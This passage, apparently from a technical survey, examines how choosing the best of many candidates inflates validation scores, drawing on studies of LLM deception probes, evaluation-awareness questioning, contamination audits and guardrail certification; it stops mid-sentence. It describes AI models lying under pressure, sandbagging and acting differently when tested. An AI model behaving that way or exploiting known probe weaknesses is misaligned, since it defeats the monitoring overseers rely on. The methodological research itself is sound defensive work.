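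The choice of metric can also change which probe is selected. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on emails, using either a few spam messages and many ordinary ones or equal numbers of each. When they tested the probes on text messages, the unequal mix gave an AUROC 0.012 higher than the equal mix, but its sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate was 0.031 lower. A team that wants to certify sensitivity should therefore select on sensitivity at the false positive rate it can tolerate, although this is often noisier than AUROC when there are few cases.

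Setting the threshold also requires honest data. If more than 5% of honest cases would exceed a threshold, the chance that 59 independent honest cases all stay at or below it is less than $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. A 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 such cases, and a 10% limit needs at least 29. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, so Gao declined to set a threshold despite an AUROC of 0.874.

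### Two thousand probes, 150 validation samples

Natarajan and colleagues assembled a validation set from three deception datasets, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from each. They scored their 2,000 probes and used an analysis of variance to measure how much each underlying choice contributed to the differences in AUROC.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
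|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |

For Gemma, the remaining 23.6% is variation that none of the four explains. These shares depend on what the team tried. The Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the 2.7% can't tell us what would have happened at layer 4. (The paper's text places this analysis on the validation set, while a figure caption refers to the evaluation datasets. If the caption is right, the decision to concentrate on instructions also drew on evaluation data.)

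The effective number of candidates is probably far below 2,000, since probes trained with the same instructions mostly had similar AUROCs. However, two probes with equal AUROCs can still make mistakes on different transcripts, and selection inflation comes from those disagreements. Natarajan and colleagues measured this more directly by correlating the probes' scores across all evaluation samples. The 16 probes aimed at specific types of deception fell into four clusters. One contained six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. Another cluster of six had an average correlation of only 0.53, and the probe for counterfeit evidence was in a cluster by itself.

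Probes in a cluster with a correlation of 0.53 disagree often enough for luck to matter, so the pool counts as more than four candidates. Even the correlation of 0.85 may overstate how much of their luck the probes share, because two working probes will both score deceptive samples higher and so correlate even if their errors are unrelated. A better guide to shared luck is how often candidates disagree about samples with the same label.

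Chance can also noticeably change a probe's score on 150 samples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives the standard error of an uninformative probe's AUROC on $n$ balanced test cases as about $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is 4.7 points for $n = 150$. The same paper finds that scanning a model's layers for the best one gains up to 6 points. On a validation set this small, a real gain from a better layer would be hard to distinguish from noise.

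Natarajan and colleagues tested the winning probe on samples that were not used to choose it. Its AUROC averaged 0.721 across ten evaluation datasets, compared with 0.689 for a baseline probe with a standard pair of instructions. One of the ten datasets may add almost no new evidence. The paper lists 54 samples for it, and if that count includes the 50 used for validation, only four were left for testing.

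No single probe did best everywhere. The gains from picking a different probe for each dataset varied enormously.

| What the model does | Baseline AUROC | Best probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubles down on an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforms on a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

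Instructions about concealment worked best for detecting deliberate underperformance, and instructions about giving the convenient answer worked best for detecting lies under pressure. With the best probe for each dataset, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues call this an oracle result because they chose each probe using the same samples they scored it on. Some of the gain over the baseline is therefore inflation from that selection.

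A split-half test measured how stable the winners were. It split each dataset in half at random, chose the best of the 16 deception probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so many of the differences between probes are real. But for doubling down on a lie, the correlation between the rankings on the two halves was only 0.20. Its probes seem to be nearly tied, which is when luck inflates a winner's score most, yet it had one of the largest gains in the table. The test reports ranks, but the winners' average AUROC on the second halves would have been more useful, because it would replace the oracle's 0.797 with a figure free of this inflation.

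### When validation picks layer 4

A team can protect its evaluation data by choosing the layer on training data alone. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of that data, scores on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for scoring.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes whether a model's answers are correct, goes further and tries to measure how much selection inflates the score. It compares an ordinary cross-validated score with one from nested cross-validation, which repeats the selection in each round using only that round's training data. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another, and the paper concludes that selection didn't inflate its results. But the search covered only ten values of one setting,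 and the ordinary score used a fixed value rather than the best-scoring one, so the comparison is weak evidence about selecting from a pool of thousands.

Choosing a probe's layer on its training data can also produce a bad probe. This happened in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers to factual questions. The answers came from three models, each acting either as a helpful assistant or as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. For each probe, they held out part of its own training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This usually gave a layer near the middle of the model, but for two probes on Llama 3.3 70B it gave layers 4 and 5.

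The RepE probe, which got layer 4, is an instruction-pair probe like the one described above. Its training conversations differ only in whether the instruction asks for honesty or dishonesty, and an early layer can probably pick up that wording without representing deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four Gemma 3 models, where probes passed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. It excludes the first 30% of layers from selection in case the system prompt gives the answer away. The self-description probe, which got layer 5, comes from just two examples that nearly any layer can distinguish: the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

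Von Klinski and colleagues replaced both layers with layers 22 and 36, which they chose by AUROC on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. They used the new layers in their main results.

| Probe and layer | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
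| Self-description, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-description, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

All figures are AUROCs, with 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. In the first column, true answers follow an assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can score well just by detecting the prompt. In the second column, both answers follow the character prompt. In the last three tests, the false answer is more likely than the true one, matches what a character privately believes, or satisfies a formatting instruction that the true answer does not.

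Rejecting a layer because the resulting probe looks bad is a selection step. If a team switches layers because it dislikes the evaluation scores, the final probe depends on the evaluation data, even if the team chose the new layer using a different dataset. Von Klinski and colleagues don't say whether they had seen the persona scores before they switched. They do disclose that the ordinary rule picked layers 4 and 5, that they switched to give the two probes an advantage, and that the probes' original developers had chosen layers in a similar way. They report the scores for the rejected layers in an appendix.

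That disclosure lets readers estimate how much the switch could matter. Choosing the luckier of two equally good layers would inflate an AUROC by about 0.56 standard errors. With 2,972 answers per model, that is roughly 0.6 points if the answers are independent. RepE's score in the first column rose by 21.7 points, which is too much for luck to explain. Switching to layer 22 also lowered RepE's score in three of the five tests. The paper's main claim is that existing probes fail, so any advantage given to those probes works against that claim.

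Even the direction of a score can be chosen based on results. The developers of the self-description probe reversed its sign because of their results, so a "Yes" to being deceptive counts towards honesty. In the first column of the table, restoring the original sign would change 0.196 to 0.804.

Nobody could have learned about the rejected layers from the main scores alone. One team might fix its layer in advance while another tries all 80 layers on the held-out set, and both could end up with the same probe. An auditor who reran each team's probe on that set would get identical results, although only the second team's score is inflated. Checking that the probe beats a simple text classifier, or that the held-out samples were absent from training, would also give both teams the same result. The auditor needs either a trustworthy record of everything the team tried or fresh labelled data.

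### Choosing among 21,699 sets of questions

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed questions as probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only when tested. The model is shown a transcript and asked several questions, such as whether the transcript looks like part of a benchmark or comes from a live product. An answer of "evaluation" counts as 1 and "deployment" as 0, and the transcript's score is the average.

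The candidates are all sets of up to five questions from a list of 20:

$$\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}+\binom{20}{4}+\binom{20}{5} = 20+190+1{,}140+4{,}845+15{,}504 = 21{,}699.$$

For each model, Li and colleagues tried every set of questions on about 130 calibration transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUROC. This search takes little compute because the model answers all 20 questions about each transcript only once, and those answers can be reused to score any set.

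At an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error on 130 balanced transcripts is about 3.9 points. If the 21,699 candidates were equally good and independent, the best score would be about four standard errors too high, or nearly 16 points. The inflation must be far smaller than that, since every set draws on the same 20 columns of answers and many sets share most of their questions. If the errors of any two sets had a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula would give about 5 points, and at 0.99 it would give 1.6. The paper doesn't report these correlations, so the actual inflation is unknown.

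Li and colleagues ran a direct check on 250 transcripts with four models. On transcripts held out from the search, the chosen sets reached AUROCs of about 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. They beat the average of 500 random sets at every size, so the search did find better questions. The held-out scores levelled off at around five to seven questions, which Li and colleagues cite in support of their limit of five. The held-out data therefore helped justify one design choice, though a fairly harmless one.

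The paper is less clear about which data its main results use. Its stated AUROC is for the full suite of 746 transcripts, which would include the calibration transcripts used to choose the questions. But according to its section on costs, the chosen questions are applied only to the remaining 80%. If the main results include the calibration transcripts, which are about a fifth of the data, five points of inflation on those transcripts would add about one point to the reported score.

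For the six models with published question sets, the winning sets averaged 0.836 on the calibration transcripts, and the same models averaged 0.838 in the main results. If selection had greatly inflated the calibration scores, the main results should have been visibly lower. The comparison shows no sign of a serious problem, but it is rough because the two averages may come from different mixes of deployment transcripts.

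Li and colleagues want to find the most awareness that questioning can bring out, so a score that is slightly too high leads them to trust a safety test a little less than they should. The same error in a deception probe's score would lead a team to trust the probe too much.

### A lucky winner and an unsuitable validation set

Let $\hat V$ be the chosen probe's score on the validation data, $V$ its true performance on the population behind those data, and $T$ its true performance on the cases that the team cares about. Then

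$$\hat V - T = (\hat V - V) + (V - T).$$

The difference $\hat V - V$ is due to luck. On average it equals the selection inflation, and it shrinks as the selection split grows. Adding more samples like those already in the split does not change $V - T$, which is due to mismatch.

RepE at layer 4 is a case of mismatch. The selection rule would most likely pick an early layer again, with greater confidence, if it had a hundred times as many conversations of the kind the probe was trained on. This is because the wording of the instruction separates those conversations. A fresh split of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem either, because the probe would pass. The certificate would be correct for conversations that begin with an instruction to be honest or dishonest.

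The validation set in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has a similar weakness. The baseline already scored 0.984 on one of its three datasets, so that dataset can hardly separate good probes from mediocre ones. None of the three comes from MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure that supplies half of the evaluation datasets and the largest gain in the table. More samples from these datasets would make the choice of probe depend less on chance, but they couldn't show which probe catches lies told under pressure.

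In *EvalDetectBench*, the mismatch comes from which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models each judge deployment transcripts written by all six, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. A question set could therefore do well on a mixed pool partly by responding to writing style, and adding more transcripts in the same proportions would preserve that advantage. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible. They also warn that their public sources probably don't match any company's real traffic.

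A team can detect luck by testing the chosen probe on a fresh sample from the validation population, because a lucky winner's score will usually fall. To detect mismatch, the team must first think of how relevant cases might differ from the validation data, then test the probe on cases with that difference. Von Klinski and colleagues found the weakness of several probes only by putting true and false answers under the same prompt. They then designed a new probe to avoid those weaknesses, and it scored 0.976 on the shared-prompt test. That is encouraging, but the score can't be used to certify the new probe because the test had influenced its design.

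A team can sometimes reduce mismatch without looking at any scores, by deciding which type of deception it is worried about and training a probe for that type. Natarajan and colleagues tried this on 16 artificial datasets, one for each type. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of them but ranked among the top three on only eight. Because the probe is chosen in advance, selection doesn't inflate its score. However, the datasets came from a model told to deceive in a specified way, and a model that deceives without being told to may have different internal activations.

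## A contamination audit that picks the best of five probe families

Picking the best-scoring probe can also distort an estimate of how much data a later test needs. This happens in contamination audits, which check whether a language model's training data included a benchmark's questions. If it did, a high score on the benchmark may reflect memory more than ability. Developers often don't publish their training data, so auditors look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence in the exact wording of the questions.

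Many audits find "no evidence of contamination", which may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak to detect contamination. An August 2026 preprint on planning such audits proposes a way to distinguish these cases, using a probe picked as the best of five.

### When "no evidence found" is informative

The power of a test is its chance of flagging a real effect. *Replication of null results* points out that a study designed for 80% power still misses the assumed effect 20% of the time when that effect is real, so readers can't interpret a null result unless they know which effect the designers assumed. An ordinary p-value can't show that an effect is negligible, because it can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Showing that requires something like a confidence interval that excludes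 every effect large enough to matter.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three contamination detection methods on cases with known answers, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a model shows more signs of training on a suspect set than on a set known to be absent from its training data. It failed to detect that all seven medical models had trained on a set of medical licensing questions. It correctly cleared the unseen test questions for all seven, but because it gave the same negative answer for both sets, these results don't show that it can tell them apart.

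Lack of data clearly contributed to the failure of another method, which generates synthetic texts for comparison. With 2,000 documents per dataset, it got 12 of 32 answers right, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "no". It got 23 right when its text generator was trained on nearly all of each dataset.

Other failures did not result from low statistical power. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers had not trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks' training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detected this difference instead of contamination. If so, adding more questions would only strengthen the false result.

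### How many items an audit needs

The preprint starts from a mixture model. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of a benchmark's items appeared in training. The model's responses to unseen items follow a distribution $P_0$ and its responses to seen items follow $P_1$, so the response to a randomly drawn item follows

$$Q_\lambda = (1-\lambda)P_0 + \lambda P_1.$$

A probe turns each response into a score $f$. The probe's efficacy is the gap between the average scores of seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items:

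$$\eta = \frac{|\mathbb{E}_1 f - \mathbb{E}_0 f|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0(f)}}.$$

If only a share $\lambda$ of the items were seen, the average score moves by $\lambda\eta$ clean standard deviations. The average of $m$ scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller than a single score, so measured on its own scale it moves by $\lambda\eta\sqrt{m}$. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate raises a flag when the average is 1.645 standard deviations too high. Its power is therefore roughly

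$$\Phi(\lambda\eta\sqrt{m} - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 80% gives the sample-size formula:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda\eta}\right)^2.$$

With 10% exposure and an efficacy of 0.5, the audit needs about 2,470 items. With only 100, its power would be about 13%, so it would report "no evidence" 87% of the time even though the model had seen a tenth of the benchmark.

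These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. With $n_0$ clean reference items, the effective sample size is $mn_0/(m+n_0)$, which cannot exceed $n_0$. The preprint's usual reference set has 250 items, so no benchmark would be large enough for this example. If the benchmark and the reference set were the same size, each would need about 4,950 items.

A better probe might need fewer items, but there is a limit to what any probe can do with the same responses. The preprint defines $D^2$ as the chi-square divergence between $P_1$ and $P_0$, a measure of how easily the two can be told apart, and proves that

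$$\text{power} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\lambda^2D^2)^m - 1}.$$

With $D = 0.5$, 10% exposure and 100 items, no test with a 5% false alarm rate has more than 32% power. The preprint also proves that $\eta \le D$. A good probe therefore shows that exposure is detectable, but if a probe is weak, a better one might still detect it.

### Picking the winner and then planning with its score

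The audit protocol has three splits. The researchers use the score-training split to fix the settings inside each probe, the calibration split, which has labelled seen and clean items, to estimate efficacy, and the audit split to measure power. All five probes use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Mean loss is the average surprise per token, and zlib-normalised loss adjusts this for how well the text compresses. Min-K% and Min-K%++ focus on the least expected tokens. Neighbourhood loss compares each item with slightly altered copies. The researchers keep the probe with the highest efficacy on the calibration split and fix this choice before computing any audit power.

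This order keeps the audit valid for the same reason that a fresh certification split keeps a certificate valid. The audit uses a permutation test, which pools the suspect items with the clean ones, reshuffles the "suspect" and "clean" labels many times and counts how often a shuffled gap is as large as the real one. If the suspect items are unseen and otherwise like the clean ones, all the shuffles are equally likely, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% for any probe chosen without the audit data. A poor probe would reduce the test's power but wouldn't push the false alarm rate above 5%.

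Selection can still inflate the winner's efficacy on the calibration split. If its true efficacy is 0.5 but it scored 0.6, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,720 items instead of 2,470, and an audit of that size has 67% power instead of 80%. With 250 seen and 250 clean calibration items, an efficacy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, and the best of five equally good, independent probes would score about 0.11 too high on average. The inflation should usually be smaller here because all five probes use the same token probabilities, which makes their errors correlated.

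This problem also arises in other fields when researchers use pilot data to plan studies. *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* (Albers and Lakens, 2018) describes a related form of selection called follow-up bias. If researchers run the main study only when the pilot suggests a feasible sample size, they mostly follow up pilots that overestimated the effect, so the main studies are too small. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives an extreme example. The true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, but an earlier study estimated it at 1.34. A study planned for 80% power using that estimate would have 20 people and a true power of 19%.

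A lower bound on the winner's efficacy has the same weakness if it is computed on the calibration split used to choose the winner. For the best of five equally good, independent probes, an exact 95% bound can be wrong up to 23% of the time. The preprint's formula for such a bound requires the probe to be fixed independently of the calibration samples and has no term for the number of probes tried. The usual correction for several candidates would allow each of the five probes a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which widens the formula's margins by about 16%. Computing the bound on a fresh calibration sample would make the correction unnecessary.

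This gap doesn't make any of the published bounds false. The preprint reports bounds for three experiments with 200 items in each group, and all three bounds are zero. An efficacy can't be negative, so a bound of zero is true whichever probe was chosen.

The first audit shows how unreliable a calibration score can be. It used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with 250 seen and 250 clean items in each split.

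| Probe | Efficacy on calibration split | Efficacy on audit split |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Min-K% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Zlib-normalised loss | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Neighbourhood loss | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Mean loss scored best of the five probe families on the calibration split, and its efficacy there implied that 96 items would give 80% power to detect 20% exposure. Its efficacy on the audit split was lower. At that level, the same formula gives a requirement of about 1,280 items, and 96 items would give only about 42% power. Selection can't explain most of this drop, because picking the best of five by chance would inflate an efficacy of this size by only about 0.12. The efficacy of two unselected probes also shifted by 0.38 each, one of them upwards. Three of the five probes exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance for shifts between splits,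 so the researchers withdrew their claim that calibration results carried over to the audit.

### Good power curves, bad budgets

A later round used larger samples and covered six channels, each pairing one model with one text source. In each channel, the researchers used the best probe's calibration efficacy to predict its power at many combinations of exposure and sample size. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in measured power ($R^2$).

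But all six channels failed a check called blind separation. A classifier given only the text, without the model's output, could tell seen items from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.95, because the two groups came from different collections. The close fit therefore shows that efficacy predicts how well a test separates two groups of texts, but not that the test was detecting memory.

The researchers fixed this by randomly splitting a single collection in half and training the model further on one half. They then ran audits at the sizes the formula recommended for 20% exposure.

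| Model | Items recommended | Power planned | Power predicted from audit-split efficacy | Power measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30 | 80% | 58% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 8 | 80% | 77% | 56% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 14 | 80% | 68% | 62% |

The preprint concludes that efficacy mostly carries over between splits and that the points are missing because the formula is unreliable at such small sample sizes. This is clearly right for Pythia-410M, where the change in efficacy accounts for only 3 of the 24 missing points. It is less convincing for the other two models. The change accounts for 12 of the 18 missing points for GPT-Neo-125M, and for Pythia-160M it implies an even lower power than the researchers measured.

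In all four channels that passed the checks in this round, the chosen probe had lower efficacy on the audit split than on the calibration split, as expected from selection inflation. But for Pythia-160M, efficacy fell from 2.41 to 1.79, more than selection inflation seems to explain. If half of the 700 items in each group went to calibration, picking the highest-scoring of five equally good probes would explain a drop of only about 0.13.

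The formula overestimates the power of the Pythia-410M audit, and part of the reason is clear. With 8 items and 20% exposure, the sample has a 17% chance of containing no seen items. The formula also assumes that scores vary no more in a contaminated benchmark than in a clean one. If seen and clean scores have the same variance within their own groups, mixing them multiplies the variance by $1 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\eta^2$. This factor is close to 1 for a weak probe and low exposure, but it is 4.4 with an efficacy of 4.62 and 20% exposure. Allowing for the extra variance lowers the predicted power from 80% to about 67%, which closes over half of the gap to the measured 56%. The preprint mentions a conservative permutation test as another possible cause, but it includes no experiment to separate the causes.

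They repeated the test on twelve new channels, nine of which passed the checks. The formula's budget failed in all nine, with measured power between 1% and 74% and a median of 67%. That median happens to match the earlier example, where selection inflation was the only problem. Here, the estimated efficacy would have to be about 19% too high to explain the median by itself. With 175 calibration items per group and a true efficacy around 2.5, picking the best of five equally good probes would make the estimate about 8% too high. Selection probably contributed, but most of the shortfall must come from something else.

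### A planner that runs the real test

The repaired method replaces the formula with simulations of the permutation test that the auditor will use. It splits the calibration data into halves A and B.

1. The researchers choose the probe on half A. They then simulate audits of increasing size on resampled versions of that half, and take the smallest size that reaches 80% power in about 90% of the versions.
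2. They try this size on half B, along with 1.5 times and twice as many items. The plan is the smallest of the three whose lower confidence limit for power is at least 80%, after a correction for having tried three sizes.
3. If no size passes, the planner abstains.

Half B works like a certification split for the plan because the researchers chose both the probe and the starting size without using it. In three of the eight channels that got a plan, the starting size failed on half B and a larger size passed.

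The eight plans delivered 78.5% to 92% power. Six reached 80%, and the other two were too close to 80% to tell whether they did. The planned sizes were 1 to 2 times the number of items the audits turned out to need, with a median ratio of 1.36, compared with 0.59 for the formula. These ratios are approximate because the researchers estimated the number needed from only 200 simulated audits per size. The guarantee on half B covers the choice among three sizes but not the chance that the 175 clean items in that half were unusual, because it treats those items as the whole population.

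The planner abstained in the ninth channel, where the formula had recommended 22 items and an audit of that size had 1% power. The preprint attributes this to a probe that didn't carry over to new data. But the planner had already failed to find an adequate size on half A, where the probe was selected with an efficacy of 2.77. This suggests the average gap was a poor guide to the test's power even on the data used for selection. Abstaining isn't always better, though. In an earlier version, the planner abstained on a channel where the formula's 190 items gave 99% power.

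A plan also covers only the kind of exposure in the calibration data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model on questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without those questions. They measured how much more familiar the exposed questions had become, in standard deviations of the clean model's scores.

| What the model saw in training | Average effect over five runs |
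|---|---|
| The exact question | 1.01 |
| A paraphrase | 0.70 |
| The question with its words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Only the answer | −0.01 |

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an audit planned for exact copies would need about twice as many items to detect paraphrases. It would have almost no chance of detecting exposure to answers alone with any number of items. The comparison is rough because the paraphrase runs used 138 questions and the others used 200.

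### A certificate that is always right and never useful

Power describes what an audit could detect, and an auditor can estimate it before looking at the suspect benchmark. The preprint also has a certificate for what the audit found, a lower bound on the share of the benchmark that the model saw. Let $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_A$ be the average scores of clean, seen and audited items, with every score between 0 and 1. The mixture model implies

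$$\lambda = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}.$$

To compute the certificate, the auditor puts a margin around each of the three sample averages, then divides the lowest plausible numerator by the highest plausible denominator. For 95% confidence, the margin for an average of $n$ items is $\sqrt{\ln(120)/(2n)}$. If the numerator or denominator is negative, the certificate is zero. The certificate exceeds the true share at most 5% of the time if the auditor chose the probe on separate data.

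With 512 audited items and 250 clean ones, the margins in the numerator are 0.068 and 0.098, so the certificate is above zero only if the audited average exceeds the clean average by more than 0.166. In the six channels from different text collections, seen items scored 0.11 to 0.26 above clean ones, so the expected difference at 20% exposure is 0.02 to 0.05. For a probe at the low end, the certificate would usually be zero even if the model had seen every item.

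The certificate was zero in every reported audit. Its coverage was 100%, but so is the coverage of a procedure that always returns "at least 0%", and the preprint calls the result vacuous. Certifying 10% exposure with equal groups would take roughly 14,000 to 79,000 items per group, far more than most benchmarks contain. Selection inflation did not cause this failure, since the margins would be just as wide if the auditor had named the best probe in advance.

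A nonzero certificate would be strong evidence of exposure. A zero is inconclusive, and what an auditor can conclude from it depends on the audit's power. If an audit with 80% power to detect 20% exposure raises no flag, exposure that high becomes less likely, though the audit would still miss it one time in five. An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't estimate the audit's power, because that requires items known to have been in the training data and similar items known to have been left out.

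A deception probe can have a valid sensitivity certificate and still leave a team unsure whether its model is deceiving anyone. Suppose a probe is known to catch 80% of deceptive transcripts and flag 5% of honest ones. If it flags 60 of 1,000 transcripts from real use, the calculation from the contamination audit gives an estimated deceptive share of $(6\% - 5\%)/(80\% - 5\%)$, or about 1.3%. But 1,000 honest transcripts would produce 60 or more flags about 9% of the time, so a 95% lower bound on the deceptive share is zero.

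## Guardrails certified on a split that selection never touched

The contamination audit's certificate was valid but never rose above zero. Priye and colleagues study the same problem in guardrails, which let an AI system's output through only when it looks trustworthy. For example, an agent's tool call either runs or goes to a human. The team wants to certify, for each reporting unit, such as a type of tool, that at least 90% of the outputs that pass are correct. A certificate's availability is the chance of obtaining it from a given amount of data.

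This certificate covers precision, which can be high even when sensitivity is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a guardrail passes 800 outputs, 40 of them bad. Then 95% of the outputs it passes are good (its precision), but it stops only 60% of the bad ones (its sensitivity). The same method keeps selection separate from certification for both rates.

Certificates quickly become harder to obtain as a team certifies more units or as the true error rate approaches the limit. Suppose that 5% of the passing outputs are wrong and the limit is 10%. For an 80% chance of certifying one unit, with a 5% risk of a false certificate, the team needs 179 passing examples. If fifty units share that risk of a false certificate, the team needs 450 passing examples for each. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, it needs 13,407 for each of the fifty.

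A team can merge small groups into larger units so that each unit has more data. Each way of merging the groups is a partition, and Priye and colleagues choose among partitions much as other teams choose among probes.

1. They divide their planning data in half. On the construction half, they fit a score for how trustworthy an output looks and build eight partitions. One tries to maximise the amount of certified traffic, one balances the examples per unit, one balances the groups per unit, and five balance the examples after shuffling the groups at random.
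2. On the selection half, they estimate how much traffic each partition would get certified, and keep the highest.
3. They refit the score and the starting thresholds on all the planning data, then freeze everything, including the order in which they will try thresholds.
4. On separate certification data, they test the thresholds in each unit, beginning with the planned one and moving down to thresholds that let more outputs through. They stop at the first failure and certify the last threshold that passed.

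The last step tests many thresholds on the same data without dividing the error chance among them. This works because it is a fixed-sequence test, which stops at the first threshold that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above 10%, only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes. If each test has an error chance of $\delta/J$, where $J$ is the number of units, a unit gets a false certificate at most $\delta/J$ of the time.

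By the union bound, the chance that at least one unit gets a false certificate is at most the sum of the units' chances, $J \times \delta/J = \delta$, even if their errors are related. Dividing the error chance equally among the units is called the Bonferroni correction. Because the split is fresh, the certificates are valid no matter how many partitions the team tried or how it chose one.

### What the held-out half gained

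In simulations, a planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than the partition that balances examples. A planner that maximised the estimated amount of certified traffic gained only 0.5 points. Using a separate half of the data for selection brought the gain to 6.0 points, although the three figures don't all come from the same simulated cases.

A matched comparison kept the eight partitions fixed and changed only the data used to choose among them. Choosing on the held-out half certified 4.8 points more traffic on average than choosing on the construction half, and did better in 53 of 64 conditions. The median gain was only 0.3 points, so a minority of conditions account for most of the benefit. The chosen partition's estimated coverage was 34 points too high when selection used the construction half and 5 points too high when it used the held-out half.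 Priye and colleagues caution that this gap reflects errors in the formula used to estimate coverage as well as selection inflation.

Scoring the partitions on all the planning data, which doubles the sample, did not beat scoring them on the held-out half alone. The median change was zero and the mean was slightly negative, because the additional data had already been used to construct the candidates. Five-fold cross-fitting didn't help either. These results support using separate data to construct and select partitions, but they don't show that an equal split is best.

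The choice of candidates mattered less. Adding the three structured partitions to the five random ones raised the result by 0.3 points on average. With only random partitions, certified coverage rose from 25.8% with one candidate to 27.4% with five, and 100 candidates did no better.

With real language models that sort requests by intent, the full method beat the balanced partition in 59 of 60 comparisons. But when it drew on the same pool as a method that chose only among random partitions, the random-only method certified more traffic for tool calls (92% against 90%) and for content moderation (88% against 72%). In simulations, the safety guarantee held for all fifteen selection methods, and the highest false-certificate rate was about 3%, against an allowed 10%.

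### Certifying all fifty probes at once

A team has three valid ways to certify a guardrail. It can freeze one choice and certify it on fresh data, certify its whole pool of candidates together and choose afterwards, or keep adding candidates while the test runs.

Learn-then-Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, certifies a pool of candidates together. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes it as multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate, the team tests the hypothesis that the candidate's true error rate is above the allowed level. The team limits the chance of wrongly rejecting any of these hypotheses, and may then deploy any candidate whose hypothesis it rejected. The candidates can come from any search, but the team has to finish the list before it uses the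 testing data.

The simplest correction divides the 5% error chance equally among the fifty equally good probes, leaving 0.1% for each. With 88 hits out of 100, the lower bound is then about 0.75 instead of 0.81, which is correct because the true sensitivity is 0.80. A probe would need at least 92 hits for a bound above 0.80, and the best of fifty independent probes reaches that only about 4% of the time. A fresh sample of 100 would typically give 80 hits and a bound of about 0.72, and it would double the total number of deceptive transcripts needed.

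The shares of the error chance don't have to be equal. Suppose earlier data favoured probe 17, and the team gives it half of the error chance and splits the rest among the other 49. Then 88 hits would certify about 0.80 for probe 17 but only 0.74 for any other probe. The team must fix these shares before seeing the certification results. Priye and colleagues tested the same idea across reporting units. The best possible shares added 3.8 points of certified coverage, and shares estimated from planning data added 1.1.

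Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, apply joint certification to medical images. They limit the share of severe cases that a policy sends to a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. This share is the counterpart of one minus a probe's sensitivity. For $M$ policies and $G$ patient groups, each policy faces one test of whether its predictions usually include the right diagnosis and $G$ tests for harm. Each test therefore gets an error chance of

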